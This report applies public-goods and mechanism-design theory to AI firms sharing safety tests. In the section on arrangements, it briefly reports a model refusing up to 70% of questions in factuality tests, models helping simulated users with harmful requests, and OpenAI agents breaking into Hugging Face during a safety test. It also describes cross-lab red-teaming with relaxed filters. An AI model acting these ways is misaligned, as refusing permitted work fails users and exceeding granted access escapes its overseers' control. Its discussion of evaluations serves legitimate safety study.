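# Getting AI firms to report costs truthfully and join shared safety testing: what public-goods theory allows

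## The problem: private costs, shared benefits and voluntary membership

AI firms test their strongest models for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur grow a virus or break into a computer network. A firm can run these tests alone, or it can join a pooled arrangement, in which several firms agree to share the cost and results of safety tests, or to share incident reports. Pooling saves money because much of the work is the same for every model. But only the firm itself knows what taking part would cost it, and in a voluntary arrangement no firm has to join. Economists have studied groups in this position since the 1950s, mostly using examples such as bridges and drainage ditches, and have proved theorems about what such groups can and cannot achieve.

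### Three firms and one test suite

Three hypothetical firms, A, B and C, are deciding whether to fund a yearly suite of biological and cyber tests together. The biological half has a precedent in a trial run in the summer of 2025 and reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model building a virus. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the then-current models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Of those with the models, 5.2% finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, which is no significant difference. The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all three developers, according to *Does frontier AI enhance novices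 in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial.

The trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models and helped to run it. Most of that was fixed: once the organisers have recruited participants, adding another firm's model is easy. METR proposed running such trials perhaps twice a year, and suggested pooled contributions from AI firms as one way to pay. Two a year at that price would come to $3.8 million. Suppose the cyber tests bring the whole suite to $8 million. (That figure and the firms' figures below are invented, to keep the arithmetic easy.)

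The results of such a suite are what economists call a public good. B can learn just as much from the findings after A has read them. Once published, they are also available to firms that paid nothing, which makes the benefit non-excludable. Any AI developer can now read how Hong and colleagues designed their tasks and how well novices do without AI, whether or not it contributed money or a model. *Incentive Games with Incomplete Information*, a 1975 conference paper by d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, describes a very similar case, in which a group of firms share an input "available to every firm regardless of its use by the others".

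There may be a second shared benefit that doesn't depend on reading reports. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three competing labs and assumes that a catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all of them stand to win. If that assumption is right, A gains whenever the tests catch a fault in B's model, whether or not A has paid. Some of the suite's benefit is still private, because a firm also gains from having its own model tested, and the organisers can refuse to test an outsider's model.

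### Why a firm overstates its cost or stays out

Taking part costs a firm more than its share of the bill. It has to lend engineers and give outsiders access to its models, possibly with the safeguards off (the biology trial ran without safety classifiers), and it risks a leak or an embarrassing result. Subtracting this private cost from the firm's gain gives its net value, before any payment. In millions of dollars a year:

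| Firm | Gain from the tests | Own cost of taking part | Net value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 16 | 4 | 12 |

The net values add up to $12 million and the suite costs $8 million, so funding it leaves the firms $4 million better off together. Suppose they agree to split the cost in proportion to the net values they report. If all three are honest, A pays $3.33 million, B $2.67 million and C $2 million.

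But only A knows that its own cost is 2. If A reports 4, its reported net value drops from 5 to 3. The reported total is then 10, still enough to cover the bill of 8, and A's share falls to 8 × 3/10, or $2.4 million, which saves A about $930,000. B and C would each save more than $1 million by adding 2 to their stated cost while the others stay honest. If all three overstate their costs this way, they report net values of 3, 2 and 1. The total of 6 is less than the bill, so the firms drop a project that would have left all three better off.

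C can also save money by staying out. Suppose half of its $4 million gain comes from reading the published results and half from having its own model tested. If C stays out, A and B still have a combined net value of $9 million and can pay for the suite themselves (assuming it is worth as much to them without C's model in it). C then gets $2 million of benefit at no cost. As an honest member it would gain only $1 million, its net value of $3 million less a payment of $2 million. So C stays out, which reduces A and B's combined gain from $3 million to $1 million and the total gain to the three firms from $4 million to $3 million.

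Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sees the wider race between AI labs as this sort of collective action problem: all would do better by cooperating, but each thinks it would gain by defecting. Felstead's remedies are mostly legal, because fear of antitrust law may keep labs from cooperating. Removing that obstacle would allow the three firms to work together, but it would not give A a reason to report its cost truthfully or C a reason to join.

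### The terms

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that deals with such problems. A *mechanism* is a set of rules that turns the firms' reports into a decision and payments. The proportional split is one mechanism for A, B and C, and an equal split would be another. A firm's *type* is what it alone knows about its costs, its models' capabilities and its gain from the arrangement. A's type includes the fact that its cost is 2 and not 4. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) uses the same vocabulary, with a regulator as the designer and model providers as the parties with private information. In a pooled arrangement, the firms write the rules for themselves, and none of them can compel the others.

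The *efficient decision* is the one with the largest total gain to all firms after costs, which here means funding the suite with all three as members. *Budget balance* means that members' payments exactly equal the cost, so A, B and C pay $8 million in total, with no outside grant. Weak balance allows a surplus. A firm's *outside option* is what it gets if it does not join. C's is worth $2 million, while A's is worth nothing, because B and C's net values total only $7 million and they would not fund the suite without A. The *participation constraint* requires that each firm, knowing its type, expect at least as much from joining as from its outside option. The proportional split violates this constraint because C gets $1 million by joining and $2 million by staying out.

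A mechanism is *truthful* if each firm does best by reporting its type correctly. The strict, dominant-strategy version requires this whatever the other firms report, while the weaker, Bayesian version requires it only on average and only if the others report correctly.

Real firms would bargain, bluff and perhaps vote rather than fill in a form and let a formula decide. The theorems still apply because of the revelation principle, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) sets out with a short proof. Suppose that, in any bargaining procedure, each firm has settled on the best way to play given its type, and the organisers then replace the procedure with a form. Each firm states its type, and the organisers carry out the moves that a firm of that type would have made. Lying on the form has the same effect as bargaining like a different type of firm, which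 the firm could have done in the original procedure but had no reason to. Honesty is therefore its best course, and the outcome is the same as before. So if no form that firms fill in truthfully can deliver some result, no negotiation can deliver it in equilibrium either.

The form has obvious practical faults. Tanaka, Farokhi and Langbort (2013) point out in *Faithful Implementations of Distributed Algorithms and Control Laws* that participants may find it hard to work out their own cost functions, and that reporting them in full gives up all privacy. The loss of privacy would matter greatly to an AI firm because its models' capabilities are part of its type.

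### A cost report is a value report

Most of the theory is about people who hide how much they want something. AI firms are more likely to exaggerate what it costs them. In the algebra these are the same thing. Write b for a firm's gain from the tests, c for its private cost, t for its payment and K for the shared bill. If the suite goes ahead, the firm ends up with

b − c − t = v − t, where v = b − c is its net value.

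Going ahead is efficient when the v's sum to at least K. In both places b and c appear only as a difference, so a firm that overstates its cost by d reports a net value of v − d, just as if it had reported its cost honestly and understated its gain by d. Whether A claims a cost of 4 instead of its true 2, or a gain of 5 instead of its true 7, the mechanism receives the same net value, 3, and A gets the same discount.

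Tanaka and colleagues write the whole theory in terms of costs, so the efficient decision minimises the sum of the participants' costs. This is the usual rule with the sign reversed. The substitution still works if the firms are choosing among many possible test suites and deciding who runs each test, but b, c and v then each depend on the choice. The theorems also allow net value to be negative, as it would be if B's cost of taking part were 6 and its gain were 5. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, assume that a participant's private value may be positive or negative.

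The equivalence assumes that a firm values a dollar of payment the same as a dollar of gain or cost, which seems reasonable for large companies and sums of this size. It applies only to incentives, because a firm's costs are easier to check than its benefits. An auditor can ask to see how many engineers A assigned to the tests, but has no comparable record of what the results were worth to A.

### Four aims at once

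The designer of a pooled arrangement wants four things: truthful reports, an efficient decision, a balanced budget and voluntary membership. A rule that never funds anything gives no firm a reason to lie or leave and balances the budget at zero, but it forgoes the $4 million. A rule that always funds the suite and splits the bill equally also removes the reason to lie, since the reports change nothing, but it buys the suite even in years when it is worth less than it costs. The proportional split would produce an efficient decision and a balanced budget if the reports were truthful. The theorems identify the assumptions under which a designer who insists on some of the four goals must give up another.

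Of these aims, voluntary membership is the one economists most openly question including. Bierbrauer (2009), in *On the legitimacy of coercion for the financing of public goods*, takes it as known that efficiency is impossible if participation constraints must hold, and asks whether they should hold at all. AI firms face this question now. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026). The three firms meant to set it up without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

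### From Samuelson to the impossibility results

Paul Samuelson argued in 1954 that no scheme could pay for public goods efficiently, because it is "in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals". Most economists agreed until Edward Clarke in 1971 and Theodore Groves in 1973 described payments that make honesty each participant's best course whatever the others report. The simplest version is the pivot mechanism. Tideman (2007), in *Letter Concerning Originality in Mechanism Design Theory*, disputes Groves's share of the credit, objecting that his 1973 paper was only about incentives in teams and that he reached public goods in 1975, in a paper with Martin Loeb on firms sharing an input. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved, as Holmstrom (1979) recounts, that no other scheme has this property if participants' preferences can take any form, and the payments under it do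 not in general add up to the cost. In 1979 d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet published a mechanism that balances the budget but makes honesty the best course only on average, and some participants would rather not join it once they know their own costs and benefits. Mailath and Postlewaite showed in 1990 that if everyone must agree, the chance of approving an efficient project falls to zero as the group grows.

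### What the theory leaves out

In these models a participant cares only about its own gain and its own money, but AI firms say they care about more. Felstead quotes OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-minded project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. He observes that the labs are nonetheless private companies with an incentive to beat their rivals. The models can represent a sincere mission as a larger b. If A values a safer world at an extra 3, its gain rises from 7 to 10 and the suite is more likely to go ahead. A would still prefer that B and C pay for it, and would still gain by overstating its cost. The motive to misreport disappears only if A cares about its rivals' money as much as its own, and no charter commits a firm to that. A more serious gap is probably that the basic models include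 no penalty for lying. A firm whose staff would object to a false report, or which fears exposure, may be more honest than the theorems assume.

The calculation also leaves out the public, because "efficient" here means efficient for the members. Gan makes the same distinction in the model of competing labs. The pace that is best for the labs jointly differs from the pace that is best for society, because the labs' total leaves out gains to consumers and losses beyond the labs' own stakes. If the three net values for the test suite came to $7 million instead of $12 million, the efficient decision for A, B and C would be not to fund the $8 million suite, even if it would have spared everyone else $100 million of harm. Honest reports would not change that decision, because no member has any reason to include the $100 million in its report.

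## Describing the arrangement: what is pooled, who pays and what each firm hides

The sums for A, B and C were easy because the example supplied every number. The designer of a real arrangement has almost none of them and must first describe what the firms share, who pays, what each firm alone knows, and what a firm gets by staying out. These facts determine which theorems apply. A result about non-excludable benefits, for example, has little bearing on a channel that only members can read.

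The leading AI companies have set up or planned three arrangements, which differ widely in what is pooled, who pays and what each firm hides. The companies exchange warnings through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Three of the companies plan a new body to set standards for testing. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models.

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

In March 2025 all the members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the risks of their most advanced models. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information. Vulnerabilities are weaknesses in a model's defences, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate the models, and the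 agreement also covers information on who is behind them. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop a biological weapon or acting autonomously.

None of these categories is specifically for a firm's own accidents. If a model wrecked a customer's files, the agreement would cover the episode only if the firm decided that it revealed a vulnerability or a worrying capability. The Forum treats incident reporting as a separate channel and hopes to make its own practices compatible with it.

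In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported in its *Progress Update* that members had shared the information the agreement covers, such as security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful work in biology and computer security. But it did not report how many items were shared or which firms shared them, so outsiders cannot tell whether six members all contribute or one contributes and the other five only read.

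Members' fees fund the Frontier Model Forum, and members' representatives sit on its board, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. The size of the fees is harder to establish. Chris Meserole, who runs the Forum, told a congressional subcommittee that it had allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations in nearly three years (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Even if members' fees had covered all of it, that would be about $600,000 per firm per year. The fee is unlikely to be the main obstacle to taking part for companies of this size.

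The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* lists at least three years of financial support among its criteria. This affects the participation constraint because a firm joins before it knows what membership will cost it in the second and third years. Suppose a firm gains 4 a year from membership, and its cost next year is equally likely to be 1 or 5. Its average net gain is 1, so it is willing to commit now. If it could wait until it knew its cost, it would leave whenever the cost was 5. The commitment covers money and attendance at the Forum's workshops, but sharing is voluntary. A member can pay its fee, read what the others contribute and offer little in return.

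Each firm knows things the others don't, such as which attacks work on its own models and what its next model can do. It also knows how much of its engineers' and lawyers' time it takes to write up a finding and clear it for release to rivals. Legal risk probably adds to that cost, since Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what firms may share under antitrust and export-control law.

A company outside the Forum does not receive the confidential material, but it can read the Forum's public guidance and benefits if the members' models become safer. The Forum also plans a pilot in which it will exchange information with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies. The current wording of the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* no longer includes the original restriction to members. The pilot could bring in more contributors, but it could also give a firm undecided about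 joining a reason to wait, unless non-members have to contribute too. The Forum gave no terms when it announced the plan.

The Forum does not appear to have published the text of the agreement. Felstead noted in 2025 that very little was public about how the sharing works, and the February 2026 update describes no penalty for a member that withholds information. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the agreement obliges a firm to do anything.

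### The planned Standards Authority

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US body to test the most capable models before release. He based the idea on FINRA, an industry-funded organisation that polices American brokers under federal supervision. Any developer whose model reached certain scores on a set of benchmarks would become a "Frontier Lab". At first these labs would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the US market. Hassabis wrote that the funding would need to be substantial and would "likely mostly come from industry", but he gave no rule for dividing the bill.

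The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning grew out of this proposal. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies had wanted the government involved, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. According to 李's Chinese-language account, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

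李 also gives the fullest list of what the Authority might do. It would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, work out how labs should fulfil their existing promises, and accredit auditors. The companies have not decided whether the Authority should run tests itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this work, but some people in the working group doubt that it has the resources to keep up.

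This choice affects both the cost and the kind of good the firms would be paying for. A body that only writes standards needs an office and some experts, and anyone can use its standards once they are public. A body that runs tests needs computing power and technical staff on the scale Hassabis has in mind, but it can turn away a firm that hasn't paid.

Membership is unsettled too. The planners expect to leave Meta and many developers of open-source models out of the first round of evaluations, although a sufficiently capable model could bring its developer in later. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Yet Meta signed the Forum's agreement, perhaps because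 the Forum asks for much less. Outsiders can't tell how much of Meta's reluctance comes from the cost, doubts about the benefit or principle.

The founders may also have a gain they would rather not report. The Straits Times reported that the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. If the accusation is even partly true, the founders benefit partly from the burden the Authority's rules place on smaller rivals. A mechanism that maximises the members' total gain would count that burden as a benefit.

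While the scheme is voluntary, a firm that stays out can still read the published standards and release its models without waiting for a review. Once the scheme becomes compulsory, as Hassabis proposes, that firm would lose access to the US market, which would make staying out nearly impossible for most developers. Hassabis also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the labs if the risks became serious enough. A firm deciding whether to join has to consider that a slowdown could cost it far more than any testing fee.

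Hassabis hoped to have the body operating before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). In late September the three companies were still discussing candidates for chief executive, and nobody had set out what enforcement powers the Authority would have. As of December 2026 it is safest to treat the Authority as a plan, which offers no evidence yet about how firms behave once they have joined.

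Tam notes in *United States* that Washington has meanwhile relied mostly on voluntary measures, including the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. But *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force recently gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The firms may therefore need auditors before the Authority exists to accredit any.

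### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

Anthropic ran its own safety tests on OpenAI's public models in June and early July 2025, and OpenAI did the same with Anthropic's that summer. Both companies published their findings on 27 August. The arrangement was a barter in which each company supplied its own tests and staff and learned in return what the other had found.

The testers used the public API, which software developers use to send requests to a model. Each company relaxed some of the safety filters outside its models that would have blocked the tests. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that Anthropic's researchers could not run tests that depend on a model's private reasoning text, and that they left out OpenAI's o3-pro because it did not work with their tools.

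The results were useful and sometimes unflattering. Bowman and colleagues found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than they had expected to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests. OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude models refused to answer as much as 70% of the time in tests of whether they made up facts. It also valued the tests in areas it had not focused on, such as whether a model would report wrongdoing to outsiders. Anthropic said OpenAI's results helped it learn about its own models' limitations. The companies shared their results with each other before publishing to reduce the risk of a serious misunderstanding. A firm considering such an exchange still has to count a rival's public criticism as a drawback.

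Neither company could easily tell how much effort the other had made. Anthropic described its tests as a selection of its strongest, but OpenAI had no obvious way to know whether Anthropic had held back its best ones. A firm can contribute less effort than it appears to, whereas the other firms could count a contribution of money.

A firm that stayed out would not have lost much, since any paying customer can use the public API and anyone can now read the two reports. The agreement mainly added the relaxed filters and an early look at the findings. Access also depends on the owner's goodwill. That same August, Anthropic cut OpenAI off from Claude over an alleged breach of contract. Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations but did not make clear whether OpenAI would still qualify, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing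 Claude models over alleged contract breach*.

A binding contract would help with that problem, and in September 2026 the companies were reportedly negotiating one but had not reached an agreement. Under the proposed terms, each would get API access to the other's commercial models and agree not to keep data from the tests, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026).

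Barter appeals to a designer because there is no common bill and so no budget to balance. But it can fail when one side gains much more than the other. Suppose, using invented figures, that having its own model tested is worth $500,000 to firm A and $200,000 to firm B, while testing the other's model costs A $100,000 and B $300,000. The swap would leave A $400,000 better off and B $100,000 worse off, so B will refuse even though the two firms together would gain $300,000.

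If A could pay B between $100,000 and $400,000, both would gain. Without payments, they can only adjust how much work each does. If B does half as much testing, and this halves both its cost and A's benefit, A gains $150,000 and B gains $50,000. Both would then agree, but their combined gain would be a third smaller than with full testing. B also has a reason to exaggerate its costs, because claiming higher costs helps it argue for doing less work.

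### What an evaluation costs, and who can see it

The biology trial, which tested what people can do with a model's help, cost $1.9 million. Tests that run entirely on computers can be much cheaper. In the Anthropic half of the exchange, an AI agent held simulated conversations with the models, and a second AI scored them. Bowman and colleagues based their misuse scores on about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns, or about 52,000 turns in total. At an assumed 10 cents a turn, those would cost about $5,200. If they ran that many for each of the six models they compared, the total would be about $31,000.

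Staff time probably cost more. Eight researchers signed the report. If each spent half of a five-week period on the exercise, at an assumed $10,000 a week for salary and overheads, their time would have cost $200,000. These assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, and staff time would still be the larger cost. OpenAI called its own tests "overall straightforward to run" and thought that shared software and standard methods would make them easier.

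Outsiders can see some of these items much better than others. OpenAI can count the requests that Anthropic sent to its models, because they passed through OpenAI's API. It can't see what Anthropic spent running its own AI agent, and can only guess at staff time from a list of names. The bill for outside experts is often the easiest item to verify, because a firm that hires a laboratory or a panel of biologists has a contract and an invoice. The firm's own staff time may be a larger item and is among the hardest to verify, though evaluators working inside the firm could make that easier.

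Delay could cost a firm more than everything else in the arrangement. Suppose a firm holds back a new model for 30 days while a standards body reviews it, and the model would have brought in an extra $1 million of profit a day. The firm loses $30 million, nearly four times the price of the $8 million test suite in the earlier example. If its engineers needed those 30 days to finish the model anyway, the wait costs it nothing. Everyone can see the release date, but only the firm knows when the model would otherwise have been ready, so a firm that wants to exaggerate its cost of taking part has good reason to overstate the delay.

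### Hidden costs, capabilities and incidents

A firm's type includes its costs, its models' capabilities and its record of incidents. The designer needs to treat the three separately because firms misreport them in different ways.

Firms are tempted to exaggerate their costs, as A was under the proportional split. The designer could remove that temptation by dividing the bill according to something public, such as revenue, but then a large firm with little to gain may stay out.

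Whether a firm wants to overstate or understate its capabilities depends on what the report is for. A firm applying to join the Forum has to show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, so it wants its models to look strong. Hassabis expects the title of Frontier Lab to bring prestige, which would give firms the same incentive. But if a high benchmark score triggers a compulsory test, a firm may prefer to score slightly below the threshold. It could submit an early version of a model and improve it after the review.

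A rival's hidden capabilities can also keep a firm from knowing its own net value. A's gain from shared testing may depend on how dangerous B's model is, and only B knows that. A's net value is then v_A(θ_A, θ_B), where θ_A and θ_B are the two firms' types, and A can't report it correctly even if it wants to. The simplest models instead assume that each firm knows its own net value, which for A is v_A(θ_A).

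In the earlier example, A gained $7 million from the tests. Suppose $5 million of that came from the chance of catching a dangerous fault in B's model. If B knows its model is too weak to do harm, A's true gain is only $2 million, which just covers its cost of taking part. A's net value drops from $5 million to zero, and the three firms' total net value drops from $12 million to $7 million, so an $8 million suite is no longer worth buying. But if B's gain is unchanged, B still expects to come out $1.33 million ahead under the proportional split, so it has no reason to tell A.

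A firm can mislead the others about its incidents without making a false statement. If it has had ten incidents and reports four, the other members can check the details of the four but have no way to learn the total. Some incidents are hard to hide because they have an outside victim. For example, 李 recounts that during a safety test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source code. But an incident on a company's own computers may have no outside witness. Honest reporting can also make a firm look unfairly bad, because a firm that monitors its models closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't.

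### The three arrangements compared

The table gives the position in December 2026, as far as public information allows.

| | Forum agreement | Standards Authority | OpenAI–Anthropic exchange |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the firms share | Vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern | Standards, rules for incident reports and accreditation of auditors; perhaps tests | Results of tests on each other's public models |
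| Who pays | Members, through fees; each firm also bears its own cost of sharing | Mostly industry, in Hassabis's proposal; no known rule for dividing the bill | Each firm supplies its own tests and staff |
| What each firm alone knows | Which attacks work on its models, and what it is holding back | What access and delay would cost it, and how capable its next model is | How much staff time it spent, and whether it used its best tests |
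| What a firm gets by staying out | Public guidance and safer rival models; perhaps a place in the pilot | Published standards and no wait for review, while the scheme is voluntary | The published reports and ordinary API access |
| Status | In force since March 2025 | A plan, with a launch target of late 2026 or early 2027 | One round in 2025; talks on a binding agreement in September 2026 |

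## Designing payments that make truthful cost reports pay

The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic involved no money, so neither company could compensate the other for a bad bargain. When firms can pay each other, the organisers of a pooled arrangement can also use payments to encourage honest cost reports. The easiest case is a single test that only one firm needs to run because the others can read the results.

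### Paying the cheapest firm the second-lowest report

Suppose three new firms, D, E and F, each gain 5 from a test's result, whoever runs it (all figures are in millions of dollars). Running the test would cost D 6, E 9 and F 13, and each firm knows only its own cost. Together they gain 15, so the test is worth running whichever firm runs it. It is most efficient for D to run it, which leaves a net gain of 9.

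The organisers ask each firm for its cost, give the job to the firm that reports the lowest cost and pay it the second-lowest reported cost. If everyone is honest, D runs the test and receives 9, so it makes a profit of 3 on the job in addition to its gain of 5 from the result. The 3 is an *information rent*, the profit that the organisers must let D keep so that it does not misreport.

D's report affects whether it gets the job but not what it is paid for it. It receives 9 whether it reports 2, 6 or 8.99. If it reports more than 9, the job goes to E and D loses its profit of 3. E can get the job only by reporting less than 6, and would then receive 6 for work that costs it 9. F would lose 7 by doing the same. Each firm can have the job at a price equal to the lowest rival report, and wants it only if its own cost is below that price. An honest report gets it the job in exactly those cases,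 so a firm doesn't need to know its rivals' costs to see that misreporting can't help it.

Paying D whatever it reported would work much worse. D would try to guess E's cost and report slightly less. If D guessed too high and reported 10, E would get the job and the test would cost 3 more than necessary.

### Splitting the price among the firms

Someone has to pay D the 9. If no government or foundation will, the obvious solution is to charge each firm a third of the price. With honest reports, each pays 3, the budget balances, and E and F each have a net gain of 2.

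But E now helps pay a price that its own report sets. If E knows that D's cost is 6, it can report 6.01. D still gets the job, the price falls to 6.01, and E's bill drops from 3 to about 2.

This is risky if E is only guessing. If D's cost turns out to be 7, E gets the job, receives 7, pays a third of that and spends 9 on the test. It ends up 0.67 ahead, but would have been 2 ahead if it had reported honestly. A small understatement is much safer. If E reports 8.9, it saves about 0.03 whenever its report sets the price. It gets the job by mistake only if the lowest rival report falls between 8.9 and 9, and then it loses less than 0.07. So unless E expects a rival's cost to be almost identical to its own, it gains on average by slightly understating its cost.

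Ordinary market prices have the same weakness when there are only a few buyers. Tanaka and colleagues give an example in which two participants divide one unit of a resource. Each wants the whole unit and bears a loss equal to the square of the amount it goes without. Supply and demand balance at a price of 1, where each participant takes half, loses 1/4 and pays 1/2, for a net cost of 3/4. If one insists that it wants only a third, the price falls to 2/3, and so does that participant's net cost. A single buyer among hundreds could not move the price this way, but there are only a handful of frontier AI firms.

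The organisers can restore honesty by basing each firm's charge only on the other firms' reports. Suppose each firm pays a third of the higher of the other two firms' reports. D and E then pay 4.33 each and F pays 3, and no firm can change its own charge by changing its report. The charges add up to 11.67, which is more than the 9 that D receives. Making the charges equal the payment to D is a separate problem.

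### The Groves payment

The same idea works for any decision, including which of several test suites to buy and who runs each part. Let x be the decision and v_i(x) firm i's net value from it. Each firm reports a net value v̂_i(x) for every possible decision, and the organisers choose x*, the decision with the largest reported total. They then charge firm i

t_i = h_i − Σ_{j≠i} v̂_j(x*),

where the sum covers all the other firms and h_i can be any amount that depends only on the other firms' reports. Naghizadeh and Liu (2015), in *A Tale of Two Mechanisms*, use this formula to study computer security, where one organisation's spending on defences also protects those connected to it.

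After paying, firm i is left with

v_i(x*) − t_i = v_i(x*) + Σ_{j≠i} v̂_j(x*) − h_i.

Firm i cannot influence h_i. The other two terms are its own true net value plus the net values the other firms report, so it wants the decision that makes that sum largest. If it reports honestly, the organisers maximise the same sum. If it lies, they may choose a decision that gives a smaller sum, and its payoff falls by the difference. Firm i therefore does best by telling the truth, whatever the other firms report.

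The price of 9 for D's work is a Groves payment. If D runs the test, E and F gain 10 between them. If D were not available, E would run it at a cost of 9, and the two would gain 1 between them. With h_D set at 1, D's charge is 1 − 10 = −9, so D receives 9.

The pivot mechanism sets h_i to the most the other firms could have gained without firm i's report. For the $8 million suite, firms A, B and C have net values of 5, 4 and 3. If the suite goes ahead, each pays an equal share of 2.67. A firm whose report changes the decision also pays a charge equal to the loss it causes the others. Claiming a cost of 4 instead of 2 saved A money under the proportional split, but it saves nothing here because the firms still fund the suite and A still pays 2.67. If A exaggerates until its reported net value is 0.5, the reported total is only 7.5 and the firms drop the suite. A then loses its own gain of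 2.33 and pays the organisers the 1.67 that B and C together would have gained.

All this assumes that each firm knows its own net value. If A's net value depends on B's hidden capabilities, B can distort what A reports, and B's payment depends partly on that report. Groves payments that make a firm honest about its own costs therefore don't by themselves make it honest about capabilities that affect other firms.

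### Why efficiency leaves no other choice

Only a price equal to the lowest rival report gives every possible firm a reason to report its cost honestly. Suppose the lowest rival report is 9. If the organisers offer 8 for the job, a firm whose cost is 8.5 would exaggerate to avoid the work, although it is the cheapest. If they offer 10, a firm whose cost is 9.5 would claim less than 9 to get the job, although its rival is cheaper. The organisers can add or subtract a fixed sum, but only if the firm gets or pays it whether or not it gets the job.

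Green and Laffont's theorem generalises this argument. *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains* (Holmström, 1979) showed that the theorem still holds when the organisers can rule out many kinds of preferences, provided the remaining ones are smoothly connected. This means that any one of them can change gradually into any other without passing through one that has been ruled out. The set of all costs between 6 and 13 meets this condition.

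To sketch the proof, let S(m, c) be the total gain when a firm's true cost is c and it reports m. Because the decision rule is efficient, S is largest when m = c. Suppose the organisers add to the Groves payment an amount g(m) that depends on the firm's own report. The firm will then maximise S(m, c) + g(m), so for it to be honest, this sum must also peak at m = c. If S and g are smooth, the slopes of S and S + g are both zero at that point, so the slope of g must be zero there too. This holds for every possible cost, so g does not vary with the firm's report, and the payment is still a Groves payment. Holmström's full proof does not assume that g is smooth.

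The result can fail if costs can take only certain separate values. If a firm's cost must be either 6 or 13 and its rival reports 9, any price between 6 and 13 keeps the firm honest. But the cost of staff time and computing can take almost any value, so this exception is probably of little use for AI firms. Holmström concluded that "for all practical purposes" a designer who wants honesty to be a dominant strategy is limited to Groves payments.

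Payments are still constrained if the designer requires only that honesty be each firm's best choice on average. Holmström notes that if the firms' types are statistically independent, each firm's payment must still equal a Groves payment in expectation. Replacing the form with a procedure of many rounds doesn't help either. Tanaka and colleagues extended the uniqueness result to such procedures, provided that the possible costs include every quadratic function. Their result requires only that following the procedure be each participant's best choice when the others follow it too, which is a weaker condition than a dominant strategy.

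### How often people tell the truth

When economists tried the pivot mechanism in the laboratory, most people did not tell the truth. In *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods* (Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac, 2000), groups of 5 or 10 people decided whether to fund a project. Each person knew only what the project was worth to them, and the experimenters explained the rule. *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism* (Homma, Wakayama and colleagues, 2017) reports that fewer than 10% of the bids in that experiment were truthful. The misreporting caused far larger losses than Attiyeh and colleagues had expected, and they could not explain it.

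One explanation, from Mori and Kawagoe (2001), is that a truthful report never earns less than a lie under the pivot mechanism, but in any particular round some lies earn just as much. Firm A, for instance, could report any net value of 1 or more and get the same result. To see why the truth is the safest choice, a person has to consider everything the others might report. When Mori and Kawagoe let some subjects experience a variety of project values, those subjects' reports moved closer to the truth. Giving people detailed tables of their possible earnings helped more. Homma and colleagues put the rise in truthful bids at 16% to 47%.

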